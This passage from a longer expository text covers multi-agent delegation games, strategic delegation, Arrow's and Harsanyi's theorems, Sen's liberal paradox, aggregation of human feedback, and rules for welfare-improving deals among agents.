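The cars lose a quarter of the welfare they could have had. Sourbut and colleagues prove that the loss can be nearly total even if every agent has its principal's exact preferences and always plays its best response. Their proof uses a Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 1, R = 1 − *x*/2, P = *x*/2 and S = 0, where *x* is a small positive number. Both agents defect, so the average payoff is *x*/2, when cooperating would have given 1 − *x*/2. The principals therefore lose 1 − *x* on a scale where 0 means everyone gets their worst payoff and 1 means everyone gets their best.

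With *x* = 0.02, the four payoffs are 1, 0.99, 0.01 and 0. An agent that defects gains 0.01 for its own principal and reduces the other principal's payoff by 0.99. Each agent defects because its principal would want the extra 0.01, and each principal ends up with 0.01 instead of 0.99. On the same scale, the loss with Row and Column's payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 is only 1/3. Because *x* can be arbitrarily close to zero, no level of control guarantees the principals a decent share of what they could have had.

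Agents with similar preferences can also fail the group. In the Traveller's Dilemma, two players each name a sum of money, and both receive the lower sum. If the sums differ, the player who named the lower one also gets a small bonus, taken from the other player. Both players therefore mostly want the lower sum to be high. But if the sums run from 2 to 100, the bonus is 2, and both players name 100, either can get 101 by naming 99 instead. The same reasoning applies at every step down to 2, and both players naming 2 is the only equilibrium. As the number of options grows, collective alignment approaches 1, while the share of the achievable payoff lost at equilibrium approaches 100%.

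### The same preferences on different scales

Suppose each agent has its principal's preferences, and together the agents always find the outcome with the highest *W*. Sourbut and colleagues prove that this outcome is then Pareto-optimal for the principals, meaning no other outcome makes one of them better off without making another worse off. But it may not have the highest *Ŵ*.

The reason is that an agent can copy its principal's preferences without copying the scale of the principal's utilities. Take two principals and two outcomes, X and Y:

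| | Principals' utilities | Principals' sum | Agents' utilities | Agents' sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10, 0 | 10 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| Y | 0, 1 | 1 | 0, 2 | 2 |

Agent 1 prefers X, as principal 1 does, and agent 2 prefers Y, as principal 2 does. But Y has the higher total utility for the agents, while X has the higher total for the principals. Comparing each agent with its own principal would not reveal the fault, because it lies in how the agents' utility scales compare with each other. The agents find the principals' best outcome if every agent's scale is the same multiple of its principal's.

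Something similar could happen with a shared token budget. If Nadia's assistant scores her jobs out of 5 and Omar's scores his out of 100, a scheduler that adds up the scores will favour Omar even if both assistants rank the jobs perfectly. Multiplying gains over a baseline would avoid this, because changing either scale doesn't change how the products rank. With X and Y, the product with a baseline of 0 favours tossing a coin between them, whichever set of utilities it uses. But the coin toss gives the principals an expected total of only 5.5, so anyone who trusts the comparison between 10 and 1 would still prefer X.

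An AI agent may have no wellbeing for a utility scale to measure, so the meaning of its scale is open to question. Sourbut and colleagues reply that cooperating agents must settle on one Pareto-optimal outcome, and that their choice implies a set of weights on their utilities. The weights might come from the instructions of the agents' principals or from the rate at which the agents exchange one resource for another, and nothing ensures that either is fair. Harsanyi's theorem, from social choice theory, gives conditions under which a group's ordering must follow a weighted sum of its members' utilities, but it doesn't determine the weights.

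### A limit on the principals' loss

The main theorem in Sourbut and colleagues combines these ways of failing into one upper limit on how far the principals fall short of their best average:

*Ŵ*(best) − *Ŵ* ≤ (4*K*/*n*) × Σ *m̂*ᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + *r*[(*W*₀ − *W*ε) + (1 − CC)(*W*(best) − *W*₀)] + *R*

The sum over principals accounts for misalignment. IAᵢ is agent *i*'s individual alignment, *m̂*ᵢ is the scale of its principal's utilities, and *K* is a constant that depends on how one measures distance. A misaligned agent therefore adds more to the limit when its principal has more at stake.

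The square bracket covers the agents' failures by their own standards, and *r* converts them into the principals' units. *W*₀ is the agents' welfare in the worst equilibrium, and *W*ε is the lowest it can fall when they make mistakes as large as their individual capability allows. Small mistakes can greatly reduce welfare. Sourbut and colleagues construct a game whose only equilibrium gives everyone their best payoff, but agents that settle for slightly less than their best reply can end up close to the worst outcome. The rest of the bracket covers poor cooperation, and CC is collective capability.

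The remainder *R* is the loss from mismatched scales. It is zero if all the scales match in proportion or if all the agents have the same preferences. In the example with X and Y, every other term is zero, so *R* is the whole loss of 4.5 per principal. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with *x* = 0.02, the cooperation term alone accounts for the loss of 0.98.

The theorem shows that principals are safe if all the terms are small, but it is less useful for estimating their loss. For the two cars on the motorway, the limit is about 3.67 per passenger. The actual loss is 2.5, and the passengers' worst outcome is a loss of 3.5, so the limit does not rule out any outcome.

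Simulations support the general pattern. Sourbut and colleagues generated random delegation games with about ten outcomes each, held three measures at 0.9 and varied the fourth. The principals' welfare rose with each measure. Alignment mattered more than capability, which they attributed to the ease of coordinating in small games. The pattern held in games with up to 1,000 outcomes, though the limit became looser. In another set of 100,000 simulated games, mismatched scales alone could reduce the principals' welfare.

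However, no AI system made any decisions in these simulations. The program took random payoffs, found the outcomes that fitted the chosen level of capability, and averaged the principals' welfare over them. This checks the mathematics but can't show which failures are common among real agents. The simulations also left out randomised choices, and the model doesn't cover an agent that serves several people or a principal who steps in. Applying the measures to real systems would also be hard, because judging an agent's capability means comparing what it did with alternatives that nobody may have observed.

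### Sending a tougher agent

So far, each principal has been assigned an agent. A principal who can choose an agent may gain by sending one that doesn't share their preferences. Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, trace this idea at least to Thomas Schelling's work in 1960 and illustrate it with a simple negotiation. A proposer makes either a low offer, worth 5 to the proposer and 1 to the responder, or a high offer, worth 1 to the proposer and 5 to the responder. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. The proposer makes the low offer because a responder who wants money will accept 1 rather than get nothing.

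Now suppose the responder hires a delegate who is paid only if she refuses a low offer or accepts a high one. A proposer who can see this contract makes the high offer. The responder receives 5 instead of 1, less the cost of hiring. The total before that cost is still 6, so the delegate has only moved money from the proposer to the responder. But if the proposer has also sent an agent that can only make low offers, the delegate will refuse the offer and both principals will get nothing.

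When both sides can choose tougher agents, the choice of agent can itself be a Prisoner's Dilemma. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, study users who tell learning agents what they want and then let the agents play a game repeatedly. In one case, two firms sell the same product, and each firm's agent decides how much to produce. The true cost of a unit is ½, and the price is 1 minus the total quantity. If both firms report their costs honestly, each agent learns to produce ⅙ and each firm earns 1⁄36.

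Suppose one firm tells its agent that a unit costs only ⅖. The agent produces more, the price falls, and the other firm's agent responds by cutting back. The first firm gains more from its rival's retreat than it loses from the lower price. The table gives both firms' true profits, multiplied by 3,600 to make whole numbers:

| | Firm 2 reports ½ (honest) | Firm 2 reports ⅖ |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 reports ½ (honest)** | 100, 100 | 64, 112 |
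| **Firm 1 reports ⅖** | 112, 64 | 72, 72 |

Understating the cost is the dominant strategy here, but both firms are worse off when both do it. Both reporting ⅖ is still an equilibrium when they can report any cost. Each agent faithfully pursues the goal it was given, and the dilemma comes from the users' choice of goal. Buyers benefit, though, because the price falls from ⅔ to ⅗, so whether the group is worse off depends on whether it includes buyers.

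Economists had found the same result for human managers. In Fershtman and Judd's (1987) *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, the owners of two competing firms pay their managers for a mixture of profits and sales. When the managers choose quantities, both owners reward sales, and each earns 28% less profit than if both had rewarded only profit, which matches the fall from 100 to 72.

### When distorted goals help

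If the managers set prices for two similar products instead, the result reverses. A manager who charges more encourages the rival to charge more too, so Fershtman and Judd find that both owners choose managers who are less keen on sales. Both firms then earn more, at their customers' expense. A tough agent is useful when it makes the rival back down, whereas a soft one is useful when the rival softens in response. In the quantity game, the distortion shrinks towards zero as the number of firms grows.

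Kolumbus and Nisan give an example in which misreporting helps both users. The first user has a dominant choice that leads to a payoff of 2. If this user exaggerates how much they like the other option, their agent chooses it often enough for the second user's agent to adapt, and the first user's payoff rises to almost 3. In games like matching pennies, where one player wants to match and the other wants to differ, each user can gain by misreporting if the other is honest, but in equilibrium both get the same payoffs as if they had both been honest.

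A user may also have reason to mislead an agent when the other agents don't react. Dube (2026), in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, proves that, with the others' behaviour fixed, the most a user can gain by misreporting is the difference in payoff between what the agent does after an honest report and the best action any report could make it take. For example, if a bidding agent can bid at most 40% of the value its user reports, and the best bid is 50% of the true value, the user can restore the best bid by overstating the value by a quarter. Dube imposed a similar cap on language models from five providers, and on every one of them inflated reports recovered money that honest reports left unclaimed.

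An agent that always made the best move available to it would remove this reason for lying, but not the reason in the two firms' case, where a false report helps because the rival's agent adapts.

### Whether the other side can see the agent's goal

A commitment works only if it changes what others do, which seems to require that they know about it. If the proposer couldn't see the delegate's contract, we might expect the responder to hire a delegate who would accept a low offer. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, argues that hidden contracts leave the Nash equilibrium outcomes unchanged when everyone knows both that the principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort and that some contract solves the usual problems between them. He adds that these conditions typically fail, and that terms written for other reasons, such as sharing risk, can then also act as commitments.

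Koçkesen and Ok point out that even if the contract is secret, the proposer may see that the responder has hired a delegate. Hiring costs money, and nobody would pay a delegate to accept a low offer they could have accepted themselves. A proposer who reasons this way will infer that the delegate would reject the low offer, and will make the high offer.

Learning agents avoid the problem in another way. In Kolumbus and Nisan's model, an agent never sees its rival's instructions but adjusts to how the rival plays. A false cost report therefore works even if no one announces it, provided the agents interact for long enough.

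Commitment can also help cooperation. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews experiments in which people who delegated to preset agents cooperated more in public goods games. It suggests this is because they couldn't change course mid-game, which limited emotional reactions to what others did. It also reports work in which delegation led to more selfish behaviour and even cheating.

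Principals who want to cooperate still have to choose agents whose strategies are compatible. Suppose the two passengers from the first table, whose payoffs match their cars', agree to take turns on the motorway, which would give each an average of 4. Each buys a car that alternates between the roads, but both cars start on the motorway. They share it on the first day and get 3 each, then share the beach road on the second day and get nothing. If neither car adjusts, they average 1.5, half of the 3 they would get if neither passenger had tried to cooperate. The passengers also needed to agree on who would take the motorway first.

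## What social choice theorems say about forming a group ordering

The two passengers only had to agree on who would take the motorway first. When a group has many plans to choose from, the obvious way to settle on one is to vote. Suppose three of the researchers, Nadia, Viktor and Omar, must choose between three ways of sharing 100 million tokens:

| Plan | Nadia | Viktor | Omar |
|---|---|---|---|
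| A | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| B | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 40 | 60 |

If each wants as many tokens as possible, Nadia ranks the plans A-B-C, Viktor ranks them B-C-A, and Omar ranks them C-A-B. The majority preferences then form a cycle: Nadia and Omar prefer A to B, Nadia and Viktor prefer B to C, and Viktor and Omar prefer C to A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) credits the Marquis de Condorcet with discovering such cycles in 1785.

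Each researcher's ordering is transitive, but the majority preference is cyclic, so no plan is best for the group. If the researchers vote in two rounds, the order of the votes decides the result. C wins if they start with A against B, A wins if they start with B against C, and B wins if they start with C against A. The group is also vulnerable to the same money pump as the stamp collector, because whichever plan it has, a majority would pay a little to switch to another.

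If three people each picked one of the six possible rankings at random, they would form a cycle only one time in 18. But dividing a fixed budget tends to produce cycles, because under any division two of the three can gain by taking tokens from the third. An even split would lose to any plan that gave Nadia and Viktor 50 million each, and that plan would lose to others.

### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other aggregation rule could do better. He listed conditions that a good rule might meet and worked out which rules meet them all. In their modern form, the conditions are:

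- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule works for every possible combination of members' orderings.
- **Social ordering:** the result is always complete and transitive, though it may contain ties.
- **Weak Pareto:** if every member strictly prefers one outcome to another, so does the group ordering.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the group's ranking of two outcomes depends only on how members rank those two.
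- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no member whose strict preferences the group ordering always follows.

Arrow proved that if there are at least three outcomes and a finite number of members, no rule meets all five conditions. Majority voting, for instance, fails only the condition that the result be an ordering.

The proof uses the majority cycle. Call a set of members decisive if the group ordering follows them whenever they all strictly prefer one outcome to another, whatever the others think. By weak Pareto, the whole group is decisive. Now take any decisive set with at least two members, divide it into two parts, and suppose that everyone has these preferences:

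| Members | Ranking |
|---|---|
| First part of the decisive set | A, B, C |
| Second part of the decisive set | B, C, A |
| Everyone else | C, A, B |

Both parts of the decisive set prefer B to C, so the group ranks B above C. The group must also compare A with B. If it ranks A at least as high as B, then it ranks A above C, even though only the first part prefers A to C. If it ranks B above A, it does so even though only the second part prefers B to A. In either case, one part prevails over everyone else on some pair. By independence, that part prevails on that pair whenever everyone else opposes it, wherever the third outcome stands in people's rankings.

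This power extends to other pairs. Suppose the first part prevailed in ranking A above C. Let its members rank the outcomes A, C, B, and let everyone else put C at the top and order A and B however they like. The group ranks A above C, as before, and C above B, because everyone does. It must therefore rank A above B, whatever the other members think about those two. Similar steps cover the remaining pairs, so the first part is decisive on every pair. We can then divide it in the same way, and continue until one member is left, who is a dictator.

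The theorem shows only that no rule satisfies all of Arrow's conditions for *every* combination of orderings. Many groups will never have preferences that cause trouble, and a group that does can still choose a plan by a rule that breaks one of the conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that some people, following the political scientist William Riker, draw the stronger conclusion that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea. The theorem also assumes that the rule receives only rankings. Arrow left out the strength of preferences because he thought that "it seems to make no sense to add the utility of one individual" to another's.

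### Ways out that use only rankings

One way to avoid the impossibility result is to give up unrestricted domain. Suppose the three researchers are deciding how many tokens to hold in reserve for emergencies. Each has a favourite amount and likes other amounts less the further they are from it in either direction. Such preferences are single-peaked, and with an odd number of voters they never produce a majority cycle. The median favourite beats every other amount in a majority vote, because more than half the voters want at least that much and more than half want no more than that.

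No ordering of A, B and C along a line makes the preferences in Condorcet's cycle single-peaked (Morreau 2025, *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*). If preferences are single-peaked, nobody ranks the middle option last, but each of the three plans is somebody's last choice. Voting can therefore settle the size of the reserve more easily than who gets the rest of the budget.

Another way out is to weaken independence. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, by Conitzer and colleagues, describes this as the general lesson of the work that followed Arrow, and gives an example with 23 voters:

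| Number of voters | 4 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | A, B, C | A, C, B | B, C, A | C, A, B | C, B, A |

The Borda count gives an option two points for each voter who ranks it first and one point for each who ranks it second. C gets 25 points, B gets 24 and A gets 20. Instant runoff eliminates the option with the fewest first places, C, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. The majority contests form a cycle here, so ranked pairs drops the closest one, A's win over B, and the remaining two give the order B, C, A. Each rule puts a different option first, so the winner depends on the rule as well as the votes.

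The same voters show how the Borda count violates independence. Suppose the nine who rank the options B, C, A switch to B, A, C. Nobody has changed how they rank A against B, but A rises to 29 points and overtakes B, which stays at 24. Stanford's *Aggregation* states a weaker condition that the Borda count does meet, under which the group's choice between two options may also depend on how many options each voter ranks between them. Early critics of Arrow's original condition included the economist Ian Little, who argued in 1952 that if tastes change, the new group ordering doesn't have to resemble the old one in any particular way.

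If the independence condition is weakened, anyone who can add options may be able to change the outcome. Suppose 52 of 100 voters prefer X to Y. A supporter of Y then proposes Y*, a near-copy that everyone ranks just below Y. Under the Borda count, which here gives two points for first place and one for second, X gets 104 points and Y gets 148, so the minority's plan wins. Under plurality voting, which counts only first choices, near-copies hurt a plan instead, because they split its supporters' votes. This is a serious weakness if AI agents submit the plans as well as rank them, since an agent can write near-copies with almost no effort.

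A group can also choose a lottery instead of a ranking. Halpern and Micha describe the maximal lottery, which no other option or lottery beats by majority on average. For the three token plans, it gives each plan a probability of ⅓. With the 23 voters, the margins are 1 vote for A over B, 3 for B over C and 7 for C over A, so the probabilities are 3⁄11 for A, 7⁄11 for B and 1⁄11 for C. The lottery avoids breaking the cycle arbitrarily. But it doesn't rank the plans, so an agent can't use it to tell which of two plans is better when the third is unavailable, and someone may still end up with no tokens.

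### Comparing one member's welfare with another's

The remaining option is to use more information than rankings contain. If Omar's jobs will save lives and Nadia's will save her an hour, most people would want to consider that. But this requires comparing one person's gains or losses with another's, which Arrow's framework rules out.

*Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control* (Shilov, Elokda and colleagues, 2025) and *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) set out which utility comparisons each welfare function needs. Both papers are about automated control of systems such as power grids and irrigation, and both draw on theorems from the 1970s onwards. They assume that the group ordering respects unanimous preferences, that its ranking of two outcomes depends only on members' utilities in those two, and that tiny changes in utility don't change it abruptly.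 They then examine which changes to the utility numbers should leave the group ranking the same. For example, if nobody can say how Nadia's unit of utility compares with Omar's, then rescaling Nadia's utilities alone shouldn't affect the ranking.

| What we can compare | Changes that must not matter | Welfare functions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Who is worse off, but not by how much | The same increasing change to everyone's utilities | The minimum |
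| Nothing between members | A separate unit and zero for each member | One member's utility alone, or the Nash product if there is a fixed baseline |
| Gains and losses, but not levels | A shared unit, with a separate zero for each member | A weighted sum |
| Gains, losses and levels | A shared unit and a shared zero | The average, with or without an adjustment for inequality |

The first row needs two more conditions. One is anonymity, which means that swapping two members' utilities doesn't change how the group ranks an outcome. Anonymity also makes the weights in the sum equal. The other condition is that taking from a better-off member to help a worse-off one never makes the outcome worse, as long as their order stays the same. Without this second condition, the group could rank outcomes by the welfare of its median member, or even its best-off one.

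The second row is close to Arrow's theorem. Utilities that represent preferences over gambles contain more information than a ranking, but the group can't use it, because independence lets the group look at only two outcomes at a time. By changing a member's zero and unit, we can turn any two numbers into any other two in the same order, so only the order can matter, and the result is again a dictatorship. Adding anonymity rules out dictatorship too, so no rule meets all the conditions. A fixed baseline gives each member a third point, which makes it meaningful to say that Nadia's gain over the baseline is twice as large in one outcome as in another. The Nash product requires only comparisons of this kind.

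Hall and colleagues illustrate these choices with homes that sell solar power to a grid that can't take it all. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two homes can each generate 6 kilowatts and the grid has 9 units of capacity. Each kilowatt from home 1 uses one unit, and each kilowatt from home 2, which is at the far end of the line, uses two.

| Rule | Home 1 sells | Home 2 sells | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
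| Lose as little power as possible (sum) | 6 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| Make the larger loss as small as possible (minimum) | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Multiply the amounts sold (Nash product) | 4.5 | 2.25 | 6.75 |

The sum is appropriate if the operator knows that a kilowatt is worth the same to both homes. If a kilowatt were worth three times as much to home 2, the sum would be highest with all the capacity given to home 2, which would sell 4.5 kilowatts while home 1 sold nothing. The allocation that maximizes the product would stay the same. An operator who doesn't know what the power is worth to each home therefore has a reason to use the product, with selling nothing as the baseline.

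Shilov and colleagues apply this to farmers who share water. The farmers' benefits are hard to compare because they grow different crops on different land, but their water rights are known. Suppose each farmer's benefit is proportional to the water they receive, and we raise each gain to the power of that farmer's rights before multiplying. Then a farmer with three times another's rights gets three times as much water, regardless of how much each gains per litre.

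Whether two people's welfare is comparable is sometimes a matter of judgment rather than measurement. Shilov and colleagues note that a planner could treat commuters' delays as comparable because everyone has 24 hours in a day. A planner could also refuse to compare them because some commuters have chosen a long journey in return for a larger house. Both positions are reasonable, and they can lead to different traffic rules.

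Designers sometimes try to avoid the question by rescaling everyone's utilities to the same range. This makes the group ranking depend on outcomes that nobody is considering. In an example from Hall and colleagues, two agents have costs of 2 and 4 in outcome X, 4 and 2 in outcome Y, and 3 and 3 in outcome Z. Each agent's costs have a range of 2, so X and Y tie. If the costs in Z change to 1 and 8, the ranges become 3 and 6, and X beats Y although the costs in X and Y haven't changed. Inequality measures have a worse fault when used as goals. The Gini index ranks costs of 3 and 3 above costs of 1 and 2, although both agents are worse off with 3 and 3.

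### Harsanyi's theorem

John Harsanyi reached the weighted sum by another route in 1955. As Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, explain, his theorem assumes that each member's preferences over gambles obey the axioms of expected utility theory, and that the group's preferences do too. It also assumes that if everyone prefers one gamble to another, so does the group. The group's utility must then be

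*U* = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ

where the weights *w*₁ to *w*ₙ are the same for every outcome.

The idea behind the proof is that a coin flip between two outcomes gives each member an expected utility halfway between the two, and must do the same for the group. A weighted sum satisfies this condition, but the minimum doesn't. Suppose one outcome gives two members utilities of 1 and 0, and another gives them 0 and 1. The minimum is 0 in both outcomes, but a coin flip between them gives each member an expected utility of ½, so the coin flip is better than either outcome if we judge by the minimum of expected utilities. Under expected utility theory, a gamble can't be better than every outcome it might lead to. That rule is sensible for one person, but a group might well prefer the coin flip because it gives both members a fair chance.

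The theorem also doesn't determine the size of the weights. Because each member's unit of utility is arbitrary, "equal weights" has no meaning until someone decides how Rosa's scale compares with Nadia's. Harsanyi argued for equal weights by imagining a chooser who has the same chance of becoming any member of the group. If the chooser is neutral about risk, they will want the highest average utility. But the chooser must already be able to compare life as Nadia with life as Rosa, and the members' preferences don't supply that comparison. Someone who worried more about ending up as the worst-off member would also choose differently.

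Harsanyi's theorem adds up utilities, which need not be proportional to welfare. Suppose we could measure welfare directly, and that Nadia and Rosa are both indifferent between a welfare of 25 for certain and a coin flip between 0 and 100. If a welfare of 0 has utility 0 and a welfare of 100 has utility 1, then a welfare of 25 has utility ½ for each of them. Giving 25 to each therefore gives the same total utility as giving 100 to one and 0 to the other, but total welfare is 50 in the first case and 100 in the second. So someone could accept Harsanyi's theorem and still reject the view that the group should maximise total welfare.

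Finally, the members must agree about probabilities. Suppose Nadia and Omar can bet ten tokens on whether the cluster will crash tonight, and each is 80% sure of winning. Both prefer to bet, so the group should too. But the bet only moves ten tokens from one to the other, so if tokens are equally valuable to both, total welfare is unchanged. AI agents with different information could easily agree on a choice like this even though their beliefs conflict.

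### Sen's Paretian liberal

Sen showed in 1970 that the Pareto condition can conflict with even a small amount of personal freedom. Stanford presents his example with two people, Prude and Lewd, and one controversial book. Prude most wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it than have Lewd read it. Lewd most wants Prude to read it, but would rather read it than have nobody read it.

| Place | Prude's ranking | Lewd's ranking |
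|---|---|---|
| Best | Nobody reads | Prude reads |
| Second | Prude reads | Lewd reads |
| Worst | Lewd reads | Nobody reads |

Suppose each person has the right to decide whether to read the book. Prude decides between "Prude reads" and "nobody reads", so the group must rank "nobody reads" above "Prude reads". Lewd decides between "Lewd reads" and "nobody reads", so the group must rank "Lewd reads" above "nobody reads". But both prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so by the Pareto condition the group must too. The three rankings form a cycle. Unlike Arrow's theorem, this result doesn't use independence.

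We can also treat a right as control over one's own action, instead of as power over the group ordering. If the two can pass the book between them, there is a fourth outcome, in which both read it. Suppose this is the worst outcome for Prude and the best for Lewd. With Prude's payoff first, the game is:

| | Lewd leaves it | Lewd reads |
|---|---|---|
| **Prude reads** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Prude leaves it** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

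This is the same Prisoner's Dilemma that Row and Column faced. Prude defects by not reading the book and Lewd defects by reading it, so Lewd reads alone. The game has a definite result that respects both rights, so there is no longer a cycle. But the result isn't Pareto-optimal, because both would prefer Prude to read alone.

Both would sign a contract under which Prude reads the book and Lewd doesn't. Each would then gain by cheating, and enforcing the contract would mean watching what they read in private. Some people will think the Pareto condition should be set aside here, since in the supposed improvement two people do what they don't want to do in order to control each other.

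The conflict arises because Prude and Lewd both have what Stanford calls nosy preferences, meaning preferences about what happens to other people. If each cared only about their own reading, Lewd would read the book, Prude would not, and neither would prefer another outcome. Nosy preferences are common in decisions about AI, such as what a chatbot may tell other users. They could also affect a shared token budget if Nadia wanted tokens for her own research and also objected to Omar's.

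### When agents use different welfare functions

So far, the group has needed only one welfare function. But if different people build the agents, they may choose different ones. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, show how this can lead to failure even if every agent is trying to be fair. Their example is an uneven Battle of the Sexes with two options, B and S:

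| | Column plays B | Column plays S |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays B** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Row plays S** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

The sum of payoffs is highest when both agents play B (5, against 4 when both play S), while the minimum payoff is highest when both play S (2, against 1). The product is 4 in both cases, but a shared coin flip between them gives expected payoffs of 3 and 1.5, with a product of 4.5. If Row's developer chose to maximize the sum and Column's chose to maximize the minimum, Row plays B, Column plays S, and both get nothing. This happens even though neither agent is selfish and each does its part in an outcome that a reasonable welfare function ranks first.

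Stastny and colleagues call this a bargaining problem because there are several Pareto-optimal equilibria and the parties prefer different ones. The problem is easier in symmetric games. If the equilibria gave (3, 2) and (2, 3), a shared coin flip between them would be acceptable under every impartial welfare function. Welfare functions can also rule out some unreasonable demands in asymmetric games. For example, no impartial welfare function selects (1, 11) over (15, 10). But two or more reasonable answers may remain, as in the game above.

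To test this, Stastny and colleagues trained simple learning agents separately and then paired them. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a similar coin-collecting game, the agents usually cooperated with partners they hadn't trained with. In asymmetric bargaining games, they did slightly worse with new partners that had the same welfare function, and much worse with partners that had a different one. In one game, some agents treated a partner's attempts to follow a different impartial welfare function as defection and punished it.

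Agents did better when they could accept more than one welfare function. Each of these agents had a list of acceptable functions and first checked whether its partner was following a different one from that list. If so, the agent picked again from the list at random. It punished only behaviour that no function on the list explained. In the repeated version of the game above, pairs failed to coordinate only if their lists had no function in common.

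However, a flexible agent that meets a stubborn one will end up using the stubborn agent's welfare function. So a developer who prefers the minimum has a reason to build an agent that accepts nothing else, which is the same reason the responder in the earlier negotiation hired a tough delegate. If the other developer insists on the sum, both get nothing. The experiments also gave each agent full knowledge of the other's payoffs, which real agents often won't have, so telling a disagreement about fairness from selfishness may be harder in practice than the experiments suggest.

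### Are preferences the right input?

Developers already combine people's preferences when they train language models on human feedback. Annotators compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to predict which they will prefer. Halpern and Micha show that with unlimited data and no limits on what the reward model can express, this method ranks responses by their Borda scores. It therefore tends to favour responses that are widely acceptable over ones that some people love and others hate. Adding near-copies of a response, which language models often produce, can also change the ranking.

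Real reward models have to score all responses with one set of parameters, which can lead them to give the lower score to a response that every annotator prefers. Comparisons also don't record how strongly annotators prefer a response. If annotators split evenly between two responses, they may all be nearly indifferent, or each half may strongly prefer its choice. Halpern and Micha report that asking each annotator for two comparisons instead of one can be enough to distinguish these cases, under some assumptions about how preferences vary.

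Conitzer and colleagues argue that problems like these are a reason to choose the aggregation rule deliberately. They propose, for example, that a jury should rank the possible responses to a prompt, and that an explicit rule should combine the rankings before training. They expect this to produce fairer and more accurate systems that more people will accept. They also consider building separate AI systems for groups that disagree. Because systems with different goals may come into conflict, they suggest that it might be best to avoid having several AIs with competing goals, or at least to design them so that conflict is less likely.

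Tan and colleagues think preferences are the wrong target. People's answers depend on the question, and may not reflect either their welfare or their considered judgement. Most users might say they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, but this doesn't settle whether developers should build one. If most annotators don't notice a certain form of discrimination, counting their judgements equally will train a model to ignore it too. Working out and satisfying everyone's combined preferences would also be an enormously difficult central planning problem, and no developer has much incentive to build a system that serves everyone impartially.

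They would instead have AI systems follow standards that the affected people negotiate for each role, such as assistant or driver. Preferences would still be useful evidence about what those standards should be. They expect people to agree on such standards more easily than on a ranking of every outcome.

The two positions are closer than they look. Conitzer and colleagues allow the "voters" in social choice to be ethical principles, and the inputs to include judgements about whether something is true or harmful as well as personal preferences. The objection to preferences is therefore mainly about the rule's inputs, and negotiated standards still need a procedure for handling disagreement. Tan and colleagues reply that people who can't agree can often just run separate systems that follow their own goals. They accept that this is dangerous when the systems make others much worse off, as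 in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Agents that share a token budget are in that position to some degree, since every token one agent uses is unavailable to the others.

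## Designing each agent's goal from the group's ordering

Suppose Nadia, Viktor, Omar and Rosa have settled on a welfare ordering, so they agree which token plans are better for the group. Someone still has to build agents that will reach a good plan. Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, describe this as an inverse problem. The designer starts with the desired outcome and looks for agent goals that will produce it, whereas game theory usually predicts the outcome from the agents' goals.

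The designer's options depend on what the designer controls. *Welfare Engineering in Practice*, by Chevaleyre, Endriss and colleagues, distinguishes control over a single agent, control over the mechanism, and control over the whole system. A company that runs its own fleet of agents controls the whole system and can give them any goals it likes. An auction site controls only the mechanism, because the bidders bring their own agents. Three of the four methods below set the agents' goals. The fourth, a system of payments, is for designers who can't.

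### Rules for accepting deals

In 2003, Endriss and Maudet, in *Welfare Engineering in Multiagent Systems*, proposed choosing a welfare ordering to suit the application and then writing a simple rule for when agents should accept a deal. They call this welfare engineering. The agents hold indivisible items, and one deal can move any number of items between any number of agents. Endriss, Maudet and colleagues (2011), in *Negotiating Socially Optimal Allocations of Resources*, prove where three such rules lead:

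| Agents accept a deal if | Payments? | Where the deals end |
|---|---|---|
| Each pays less than it gains, or receives more than it loses | Yes | The highest total utility |
| None of them loses and at least one gains | No | A Pareto-optimal allocation |
| The worst-off participant has more afterwards than the worst-off had before | No | The highest minimum utility |

The three proofs follow the same pattern. Every deal moves the group up an ordering (the total for the first two rules, leximin for the third), so the group never returns to an earlier allocation. The number of allocations is finite, so the deals must stop. They can stop only at an optimal allocation, because from any other allocation a single deal to a better one would still satisfy the rule. With payments, a deal is acceptable exactly when it raises the total. For example, if a deal raises the total by 6 among three agents,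 suitable payments can leave each of them 2 better off.

In Endriss and Maudet's example, Bob starts with an empty glass and Mary starts with a bottle of wine.

| Items held | Bob's utility | Mary's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Glass | 3 | 5 |
| Wine | 12 | 7 |
| Both | 15 | 17 |

At the start, Bob has 3 and Mary has 7. If they swap, Bob has 12 and Mary has 5, so the total rises from 10 to 17 and the minimum rises from 3 to 5. The egalitarian rule allows the swap, but the Pareto rule doesn't because Mary would lose 2. The starting allocation is Pareto-optimal, so no deals take place under the Pareto rule.

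If payments are possible, Bob can offer Mary anything between 2 and 9 for the swap. A payment of 5.5 leaves each of them 3.5 better off. Mary could instead buy the glass for between 3 and 10, which also gives a total of 17 but leaves Bob with only the money. The payment rule allows either deal because it depends only on the total.

A rule that sounds egalitarian can give the wrong result. If Bob and Mary accepted only deals that narrowed the gap between them, they would refuse the swap, because it widens the gap from 4 to 7. Endriss and Maudet therefore look at the worst-off participant instead.

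### Why simple deals may not be enough

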